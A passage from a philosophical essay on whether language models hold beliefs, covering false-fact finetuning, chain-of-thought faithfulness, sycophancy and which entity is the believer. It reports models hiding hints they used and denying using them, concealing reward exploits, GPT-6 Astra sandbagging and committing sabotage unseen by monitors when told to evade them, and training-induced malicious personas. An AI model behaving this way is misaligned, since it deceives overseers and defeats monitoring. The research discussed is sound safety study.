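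The warning about false training resembles the debriefing in the suicide-note experiments, where researchers told students that their scores were invented. The models, like the students, lost only a little of their confidence. Unlike the students, the models weren't told which of their views was affected. Both the models and the students might have responded to something more specific, so these results don't show that the models lacked the capacity.

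### A model that accepts whatever is in the tag

Training on documents requires a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then put new facts between the markers and counted an answer as showing belief only if the model relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

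On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model trained on many facts did worse under pressure than models trained on documents about the particular fact, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts. The models trained on documents had become worse at this, so training on thousands of documents about one false claim can also affect how a model handles unrelated claims.

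Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026. For each middle layer, it estimates how the activity there affects the network's final state and translates the result into words. It can therefore reveal content that a model could express but leaves out of its answer. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. In the trained model, they hardly appeared. This suggests that the original model was answering as if a claim were true while representing it as false, and that the trained model was not doing this. But the method counts only certain words, so it would miss doubts that the model encodes in some other way.

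Researchers disagree about whether prompting alone can change a model's beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts an earlier answer may be sincere both times. They add that, for current models, there may be no fact about whether a prompt has changed the model's beliefs.

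Sutradhar and Roger score a model as failing to believe a fact if it relies on the fact but adds that its prompt states it, even though the model has correctly identified its source. Nobody would deny that the neighbour believes the bridge will hold just because he mentions his uncle. They score models this way because one that cites the prompt may only be following an instruction, and this is a sensible precaution when testing how models would behave if a fact were true. But it means that models score better when they treat a claim as their own knowledge and leave out where it came from. In some answers, the trained model also made up authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

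### Why a supporting story is not yet a justification

Comparing model editing with training on documents gives some support to the idea that content depends on connections with other claims. An edited model that answers "450°F" but designs an ordinary oven has an isolated claim, much like Stich's Paul. Slocum and colleagues also found that, with the number of documents held at 40,000, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks that used the fact indirectly. An atomist could reply that all these models have the same content and differ only in their other beliefs.

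These experiments can't isolate the effect of justification, which is what content dependence is about, because the documents supply reasons for the false fact together with its consequences. Perhaps a model learns to design a hotter oven only because it has read about hotter ovens, and the arguments for baking at 450°F have no effect.

Another result suggests that the models did not treat the documents as evidence as a careful reader would. The researchers rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional or absent, but this made no difference to how far the models accepted the facts. A haulier reading about a bridge would care whether the source was the county engineer or someone unidentified. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Other researchers have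 found that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable, so this insensitivity to sources may not be general.

A person who had read thousands of consistent reports about a bridge, all forged, could be justified in believing them, so the falsity of the documents isn't the problem. On an internalist view, the documents might give the model good reasons too, if they were still within its perspective. But an experiment that shows only that the training worked can't establish the further point that the model affirms the claim for any reason in the documents.

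An experiment on grounds would have to vary the reasons for a claim while keeping its consequences fixed. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that give thick steel as the reason to think the old bridge is strong, and another on documents that give the bridge's thirty years of heavy traffic as the reason. Both sets would contain the same claims about which lorries can cross. The researchers would then tell both copies that the drawings overstated the thickness of the steel. If only the first copy became less confident that the bridge is strong, across many wordings, that would be good evidence that the two copies accept the sentence "The old bridge is strong" on different grounds. What they accept might still have the same content, as it does for the engineer and her neighbour when the news about the steel worries only her.

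## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

An experimenter could ask a copy whether it relies on the steel or on the traffic, but the copy's explanation may cite something that had no effect on its answer. If a belief's grounds matter to its identity, or if believing something involves being able to defend it, we need to know how often a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its answers.

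Many models now write out reasons without being asked. They work through a question in text, called a chain of thought, before answering it. This reasoning can affect the answer because it comes first. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding them when their final answers are right.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. It can be unfaithful because the model would have given the same answer whatever the reasoning said. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful because it leaves out something that affected the answer.

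### The hint experiment

To look for influences that the reasoning leaves out, researchers add one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with multiple-choice questions, in four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
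4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged sample questions so that the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than earlier models did, but cautions that this doesn't make them highly faithful.

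In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, led by Yanda Chen, tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them in its reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

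Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful. The rates also depended on the judging method. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case, as did a second method that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and added no text.

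| Hint for a wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

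The gap for the professor's opinion arises because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an opinion and then present its answer as the result of a calculation. In Neta's terms, Claude Sonnet 4 was looking for the reason for which the model answered, while the keyword search counted any mention of a reason why it answered.

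These rates have other limits. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Adding any text to a question can also change an unstable answer, so a few of the switches may have had nothing to do with what the hint said. The hint is also only one of many influences on an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a model reconsiders an option because of a professor's opinion, then chooses it because of an argument it finds. Reasoning that gives only the argument is incomplete, but the argument may still be one of the model's grounds. This defence doesn't cover cases in which a model denies using the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in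 a question, although the tests showed that they had used them.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the difference could also arise because developers train models to give short, tidy answers. Either way, a reason's absence from the answer doesn't show that the model can't report it.

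### Reading the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. For this purpose they measure monitorability, which is how well someone can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. Unfaithful reasoning can still be monitorable, since reasoning that leaves out a professor's hint might still reveal a plan to delete someone's files.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected and could sometimes commit sabotage that the company's monitors missed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger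 wording from the model card, the release's technical document, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a code within ordinary text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The overview gives no rate to compare with the results of the hint experiments. But its finding about control is relevant, because the better a model can adjust its reasoning to suit instructions, the weaker the case for treating that reasoning as a record of what produced the answer.

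### People who explain their own choices

People also give inaccurate explanations. In a 1977 article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

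Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what influences them. They rely on shared ideas about what makes someone like a product, so their explanations are much like an outsider's. A language model could do something similar, since its training text is full of people's explanations.

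A model shouldn't have to correctly identify what led to its answer to count as believing it. By that standard, the shoppers didn't believe that the pair on the right was the best, when they plainly did, at least for the moment. The standard would also deny people many of their other beliefs, since most people can't say where they learned, for example, that tigers are native to Asia.

But the comparison doesn't excuse every omission. The position of the stockings is no reason to think they are better made, so the shoppers overlooked a cause of their belief but perhaps not a ground for it. A professor's opinion, by contrast, is a reason to accept an answer. A model that switches its answer because of the professor and then uses chemistry to justify it resembles the neighbour when he trusts his uncle but recites the engineer's figures.

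The stocking study also doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The engineer can correctly say that she relied on her calculation, because she did it step by step on paper and would have reached a different conclusion if the figures had come out differently. A chain of thought can likewise be an accurate account of a model's reasons when the answer depends on it.

### Challenges that offer no evidence

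Another way to find out what a model's answers rest on is to object to them. If an answer rests on evidence, an objection that adds no evidence should have little effect, except perhaps to prompt a second look. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, and followed each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows how many right answers each model dropped and how many wrong answers it corrected.

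| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": dropped | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": dropped | "You are wrong!": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but under a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 7% when asked whether it was sure and 71% when told it was wrong. Neither message contained any information about the question, so the differences must come from how each model responds to the wording. The study is small, and its authors work for the company TELUS Digital, but the largest differences are too big to be chance.

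A challenge can also do good. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models and varied how much they could write before answering again. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 word fragments, it dropped 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With room for 1,024, it dropped 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers dropped, the change in accuracy is

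Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time in the longer test. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). If *a* is a model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it loses, the challenge helps whenever *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is about 76% here. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

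The corrections suggest that the longer reply let the model work through the question again, much as the engineer might recheck her arithmetic when someone doubts her. The challenge prompted the correction but didn't justify the new answer. Still, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain why it abandoned right answers when challenged.

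Reconsidering a question helps a model less when it must recall facts. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 short-answer trivia questions, and it got 119 right. After the reply "I think that's wrong", the model dropped 71 of its right answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones. It dropped 77 right answers when the user's reply stated a wrong answer without any criticism, and corrected 57 wrong ones when the reply stated the right answer. So the direction of the change depended mostly on which answer the user named.

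A user's word can be evidence, so it isn't always irrational to be moved by it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a false claim more often when its source seems more credible, for instance because the prompt gives the source a better record of accuracy. The user wasn't the strongest influence. Some of what looks like a wish to please may therefore be trust in testimony, like the neighbour's trust in his uncle. But an anonymous "You are wrong!" is testimony too weak to justify dropping 71% of one's right answers.

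### Counter-evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model's answer was right, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked the model whether it was sure. When its answer was wrong, they gave it a reference note, such as a passage from Wikipedia or a worked solution. On average, Qwen3-8B dropped 17% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 54% of its wrong ones with the note. Gemma-3-4B dropped 50% and corrected 60%. The two Llama models dropped 71% and 74% but corrected only 61% and 64%, so unsupported pressure changed their answers at least as often as evidence did. When the researchers presented the same notes as the user's own opinion, all four models corrected fewer answers.

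Even a correction doesn't prove that the model weighed the evidence. Tran collected questions that several models had answered wrongly twice, and gave the models one retrieved sentence about each. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while sentences without it corrected at most 12%. We would expect this result from a model that responds to evidence, but also from one that repeats any plausible name it is given. Qwen2.5-7B often adopted names that came with no evidence.

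To separate these explanations, researchers can vary how well the new material supports an answer. The results are mixed:

- *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that every model it tested became more confident in a hypothesis, on average, after supporting findings and less confident after contrary ones. Inconclusive findings had little effect.
- *DERELAB* (2026) compared how far a model's confidence moved after relevant and irrelevant updates. Only GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B consistently moved more for relevant ones. GPT-5.1's shifts were about 1.3 times as large for relevant updates, though irrelevant ones wrongly changed its answer less than 1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B reacted more strongly to irrelevant updates on the easy problems.
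- Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, answered models' right answers with a coherent argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 switched 23.4% of the time, Qwen3.5-35B 17.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes.
- *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) altered medical evidence so that it concerned absurd or dangerous treatments. Models mostly went on giving the answers that the evidence implied, and hardly ever said that they were uncertain. A careful reader would have questioned the evidence.

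Some recent models separate evidence from pressure better than small or older ones, but not all newer models do. GPT-5.1 did well on relevance, yet its successor GPT-5.2 gave up most of its right answers when asked whether it was sure. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports large differences even among older models. GPT-4o followed 8.3% of wrong suggestions and 79.9% of right ones. Neither kind came with evidence, so GPT-4o must have used information of its own to tell them apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed 47.6% of wrong suggestions and 99.8% of right ones, and the small SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion.

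Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers on a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it corrected its errors about 50 points less often when given evidence. The parts of the network involved in the two behaviours overlapped substantially. Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence separately and reports improvement on every measure in five models, which suggests that the conflict isn't inevitable.

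### Missing grounds, unreported grounds and abandoned claims

Suppose a model affirms that the old bridge will hold, and no change researchers make to its training text or prompt affects its answer. Then there is no sign that it has grounds. If it also lacks the capacity to respond to evidence, attitude dependence implies that its state is not a belief. A hint experiment can't reveal this failure, because it keeps only the cases where something affected the answer. But a model can have the capacity even if it has no grounds at the moment. The woman who forgot the newspaper article may have no grounds either, but she would still take cracks in the bridge seriously.

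A different model might become less confident on learning that the steel is thin, yet explain its answer by citing only the thirty years of traffic. It has a ground that it doesn't report. None of the three dependence claims requires believers to report their grounds accurately, so this failure is no reason to deny that the model has a belief. But it makes basis dependence harder to apply, because two copies with different grounds could give the same explanation.

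A model can also report its ground correctly and then fail to stand by what it said. It might cite the thickness of the steel, accept that the steel is thin, but still repeat that the bridge will hold without giving another reason. Or it might withdraw the claim when a user asks "Are you sure?" and make it again two messages later. On Brandom's account, such behaviour is evidence that the model never undertook a commitment. This behaviour would bear on content dependence only if it were so general that nothing the model said counted for or against anything else, as with the parrot.

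A model's earlier answers do affect its later ones. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to favour their own earlier choice but also gave too much weight to advice against it. In one condition, where the prompt hid the earlier answer, they changed their minds up to 85% of the time. Nikeghbal and colleagues told models that the argument for the wrong option was one they had written in an earlier session. Every model then switched more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The models had written the arguments, but only on the researchers' instructions, which the prompt didn't mention. A person in that position could object that she never held the view. Whether a model could make the same objection depends on whether the earlier session and the later one belong to a single believer.

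## Which entity holds a language model's beliefs

Suppose a user tells a language model that one of an old bridge's supports has cracked through, and the model withdraws its claim that the bridge will hold. At the same moment, it tells another user that the bridge is fine. A person who did both would be contradicting herself, but whether the model contradicts itself depends on whether one believer takes part in both conversations. The same question affects whether the first user's report is a reason to doubt the bridge in the second conversation. If two people were involved, such as an inspector who knew about the crack and his neighbour, the neighbour would have no reason to doubt the bridge until someone told him about it.

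There are four main candidates for the believer. One is the model's trained weights, which are the same in every conversation. Another is a single conversation, meaning the weights together with the text in the context window. A third is the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant. The fourth is the larger system a company builds around the model, with search tools and memory that lasts across conversations.

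### From the weights to the conversation

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the holder of the beliefs is something close to a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his three reasons for rejecting the model itself as the holder. First, a model is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist without anyone running it. Second, a model doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing a user talks to seems to. Third, a model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single character fits all its behaviour.

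The hardware that runs the model is no better a candidate, because a company may process successive messages of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can work on many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore looks for something that lasts through the conversation, which he calls a thread. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before. It can include more than one model. Some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

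Chalmers makes this claim about what he calls quasi-beliefs. Something has a quasi-belief that the bridge will hold if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who believes the bridge will hold. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the layout of a flat. So Chalmers's argument identifies which thing would have the beliefs, but doesn't establish that it has any.

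Congdon objects that threads are hard to identify. Two different models could alternate, each writing one word fragment at a time, and he would expect the text to be coherent. He concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single fragments. But nothing that lasts for one fragment could revise or defend a belief. A better response is to require a believer to do more than produce coherent text.

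Beckmann and Butlin look for a connection inside the network. As a model processes each word fragment, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can look up, so those steps receive some of the earlier internal activity as well as the text. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A state representing "rabbit" was active before the line began, and the stored numbers carried it forward to the end of the line. If a service switched to another model halfway through, the new model could not use those numbers, so it would have to process the text from the beginning and might aim for "habit" instead.

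Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer what they call the virtual instance, one model running on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. If the same model continues the conversation on another server, it usually has to process the text again, but it ends up with almost exactly the same internal states. If a different model takes over, they think a new mind replaces the old one.

Their view fits better than Chalmers's with the idea that a believer has grounds. Suppose a model infers from the thickness of the steel that the bridge will hold, but writes down only the conclusion. A second model then takes over and receives the conclusion without the reason. If a single believer lasted through the switch, it would have lost its grounds all at once, without any reasoning or forgetting. It is more natural to compare the second model to an engineer who takes over a colleague's file.

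Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation with one model contains no lasting believer. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next, and he calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". The stored numbers are good evidence against his claim that nothing else connects the steps. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step at the 101st fragment can draw on 64,000 links to earlier steps. But what the links carry matters more than how many there are, and the rhyming experiment is better evidence that they carry something like an intention.

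Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, use interpretationism to reach a similar conclusion. They look for the entity whose behaviour an observer can predict well by attributing a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. A model as a whole fails this test because it pursues different aims in different conversations, but a single conversation does better. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman predict what a model will do in a conversation by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives it.

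This works less well when a conversation drifts. Chalmers receives emails from people who say that a new being, which he calls Aura, has gradually emerged from their conversations with a model. Aura says it is conscious and has projects of its own, although the user may never have asked the model to play this role. Someone who assumed that the model was a helpful assistant with a few extra goals would not predict this.

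Goldstein and Lederman's test also gives a less clear result for the bridge. If a model affirms in nearly every conversation that the bridge will hold, an observer can predict its answers by attributing one belief to the model, which is simpler than attributing a separate belief to each of a thousand conversations. Goldstein and Lederman could reply that a believer needs a coherent set of beliefs and desires, and that the model as a whole doesn't have one. But researchers can measure how much conversations with the same model have in common.

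### The branching experiment

Smolin and Wilder, who found that a single degree of belief predicts many of a strong model's answers, also tested whether that degree of belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. They used 30 cases from each of their three domains and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case they did the following:

1. They asked the model to reason about the unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, without asking for a number.
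2. They repeated this to get five separate stretches of reasoning. These differ because the program picks word fragments partly at random.
3. They continued five times from each stretch, each time asking for a probability.

That gave 25 probabilities for each case, or 750 for each model in each domain. If the stretch of reasoning made no difference, answers that shared one would be no more alike than the rest. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder used the intraclass correlation:

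ICC = *V*ᵇ / (*V*ᵇ + *V*ʷ)

Here *V*ᵇ is the variance between stretches of reasoning and *V*ʷ is the variance among answers that follow the same stretch. The result was typically about 0.5, so differences in reasoning accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

The ratio doesn't show how far apart the answers were. The ICC would be 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5 if both standard deviations were 10 percentage points, and it would also be 0.5 if both were 1 point. Two runs of the model could give noticeably different answers about the patient in the first case, but their answers would be nearly the same in the second.

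In a further test, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 stretches of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one. They then predicted some of the answers from others, which came either from the same stretch of reasoning or from a different one about the same case. Answers from a different stretch usually had some predictive value, but answers from the same stretch generally worked better, and sometimes much better.

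Smolin and Wilder conclude that runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of individual runs. The evidence for the differences is good, since the patient and the weights stayed the same and only the reasoning varied. The evidence that the similarity comes from the weights is weaker, because every run read the same patient's profile, and two doctors who read it would probably give similar estimates too. To test what the weights contribute, researchers could check whether one run's answers predict those of another run of the same model better than those of a different model.

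The experiment also compares only the runs' estimates. Two runs could reach the same estimate on different grounds, and if a belief's identity depends on its grounds, those runs would hold different beliefs.

### The character

*Role Play with Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan and two colleagues, gave an early account of the character. It describes a model as able to play a vast range of characters, depending on the text it is given. One can take this to mean that there is no believer at all, because the model is too unlike a person to hold beliefs and the characters are as short-lived as parts in an improvised play.

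Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during initial training, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user of an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story that the model writes.

Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found some evidence that characters have a basis inside the network. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then often expressed hostile or deceptive views when answering test questions on other subjects, while a version trained on secure code did not. Researchers later traced such changes to a few directions in the network's internal activity. Increasing activity along one of these directions makes a model's answers malicious on almost any subject, and reducing it suppresses the malicious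 answers.

Beckmann and Butlin call a stable character of this kind a persona and distinguish it from a role. When researchers have a model play a historical figure such as Charles Darwin, its internal states for true and false claims stay largely the same. The training that produces malicious answers changes those states more widely. Congdon also objects that a model's quasi-beliefs are hardly psychological states if one prompt telling it to act as a villain can reverse them. The distinction answers part of this objection, because a model that follows such a prompt may only be playing a role, as an actor can say that a bridge is safe without believing it.

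Beckmann and Butlin offer two ways of counting believers by persona. One is the instance-persona view, on which a believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If a conversation drifts from the Assistant persona to another persona, Aura, a new mind replaces the old one. This gives each mind a coherent set of beliefs and values, but Aura would start with access to everything the Assistant had worked out. People whose personalities change drastically also keep their memories, and we usually say they are still the same person.

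On the model-persona view, the Assistant is one mind in every conversation that a given model has as the Assistant. If someone loses her account, starts again with the same model and coaxes it back into being Aura, it is natural to say that she has to some extent recovered the old Aura. But no memory links the two conversations, and one mind can have contradictory beliefs if different users tell it different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would be like a tree with many branches. A person's beliefs can change over time because of her experiences, and they think it is no stranger for beliefs to differ between branches for the same reason.

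Both views would be easier to accept if personas had clear boundaries, and the evidence that they do is still partial. In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had become Aura and slightly altered the numbers stored from its earlier replies, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original numbers and a language model all ten times with the altered ones. This suggests that stored internal states help keep a character going through a conversation. It doesn't support the idea that a character continues across conversations, because those numbers belong to a single conversation.

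### The larger system

Shanahan had already separated the model from the system around it in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He denied that a simple question-answering program has beliefs in the proper sense, partly because it cannot check what it says, but he thought the idea of the whole system having them at least makes sense. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of a simple chatbot that is asked whether a pot is full of water but can't go over and look. He thinks people need less caution in using the word "belief" as developers add more abilities.

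A search tool lets a system look for an inspection report on the bridge, and a stored memory lets it carry a correction from one conversation to the next. These abilities make the system a better candidate for a believer that has grounds and can revise its beliefs. But it is hard to say what the system includes. If it includes everything its tools can find, it contains every report on the bridge, even those that contradict one another. It is more plausible to count only what it has retrieved or stored, as we count what a person has read and not everything in the library. If a company keeps a separate memory for each user, there may be one believer per user rather than one for the whole service.

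### One claim in two conversations

Suppose a haulier asks a model whether the old bridge will hold ten tonnes, and it answers yes from its training alone. In a separate conversation, a driver asks the same model the same question. The model uses a search tool to find an inspection report that gives the bridge's capacity as twelve tonnes, and answers yes. It would have answered no if the report had given six tonnes. The table shows which beliefs and commitments each candidate would have, assuming it can have any.

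| Candidate | Related beliefs | Grounds for the claim | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained weights** | Whatever training left about bridges, steel and loads | Traces of the training text, but not the report | None, since the weights assert nothing until someone runs them |
| **One conversation** | The same, plus anything that has come up in that conversation | For the haulier's, the traces; for the driver's, the report and perhaps the traces | Only the claims made in that conversation |
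| **Character across conversations** | The shared beliefs, plus different additions in each branch | The traces in one branch and the report in the other | Both answers, though neither conversation has a record of the other |
| **Larger system** | All of these, plus its stored notes | Both, if it stores the report | Both answers, if it keeps a record of them |

(A character that exists only within one conversation has the same grounds as that conversation.)

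According to content dependence, the belief has the same content whichever candidate is the believer. Both conversations use the same weights, so the same findings should count for or against the claim in each. If the haulier and the driver both mention a cracked support, the model should withdraw its answer to both. The crack is new evidence about the bridge, but it doesn't change what counts as evidence.

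Under attitude dependence, a state is a belief only if its holder can respond to evidence, so the number of beliefs depends on which candidates can do so. The weights can't in ordinary use, so if they are the only candidate, there is no belief. If each conversation is a believer and can respond to evidence, two believers hold the belief. If the driver then reports a crack, his conversation may lose the belief while the haulier's keeps it. A character that spans both conversations would change its mind in only one of them. A system with a shared memory could store the driver's report and use it the next time the haulier asks, which is closer to how a person changes her mind.

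If each conversation is a separate believer, there are two token beliefs whether or not basis dependence is true, just as the engineer and her neighbour have one each. Basis dependence adds only that the driver's conversation could not have had the same token belief without the report. If instead one character or system takes part in both conversations, basis dependence implies that it has two token beliefs with the same content, because one rests on training and the other on the report.

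Someone who rejects basis dependence can count one belief or two, depending on the system. If a system stores the report and uses it in later conversations, the simplest view is that it has one belief with two grounds, like the engineer who has both a calculation and an inspector's word. A character whose conversations never affect one another is more like a mind divided into fragments, each with its own copy of the belief. It would have two token beliefs because the copies are separate, even if both rested on the same report.

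A shared memory can also separate a belief from its grounds. Suppose that after the driver's conversation, the system saves a note that the old bridge will hold ten tonnes, but doesn't save where the claim came from. If the inspector later withdraws his report, nothing in the note connects it with the withdrawal, and the system may repeat the claim to the haulier. If the note named the report, the system could check whether the report still stood, much as Doyle's program does with its recorded reasons.
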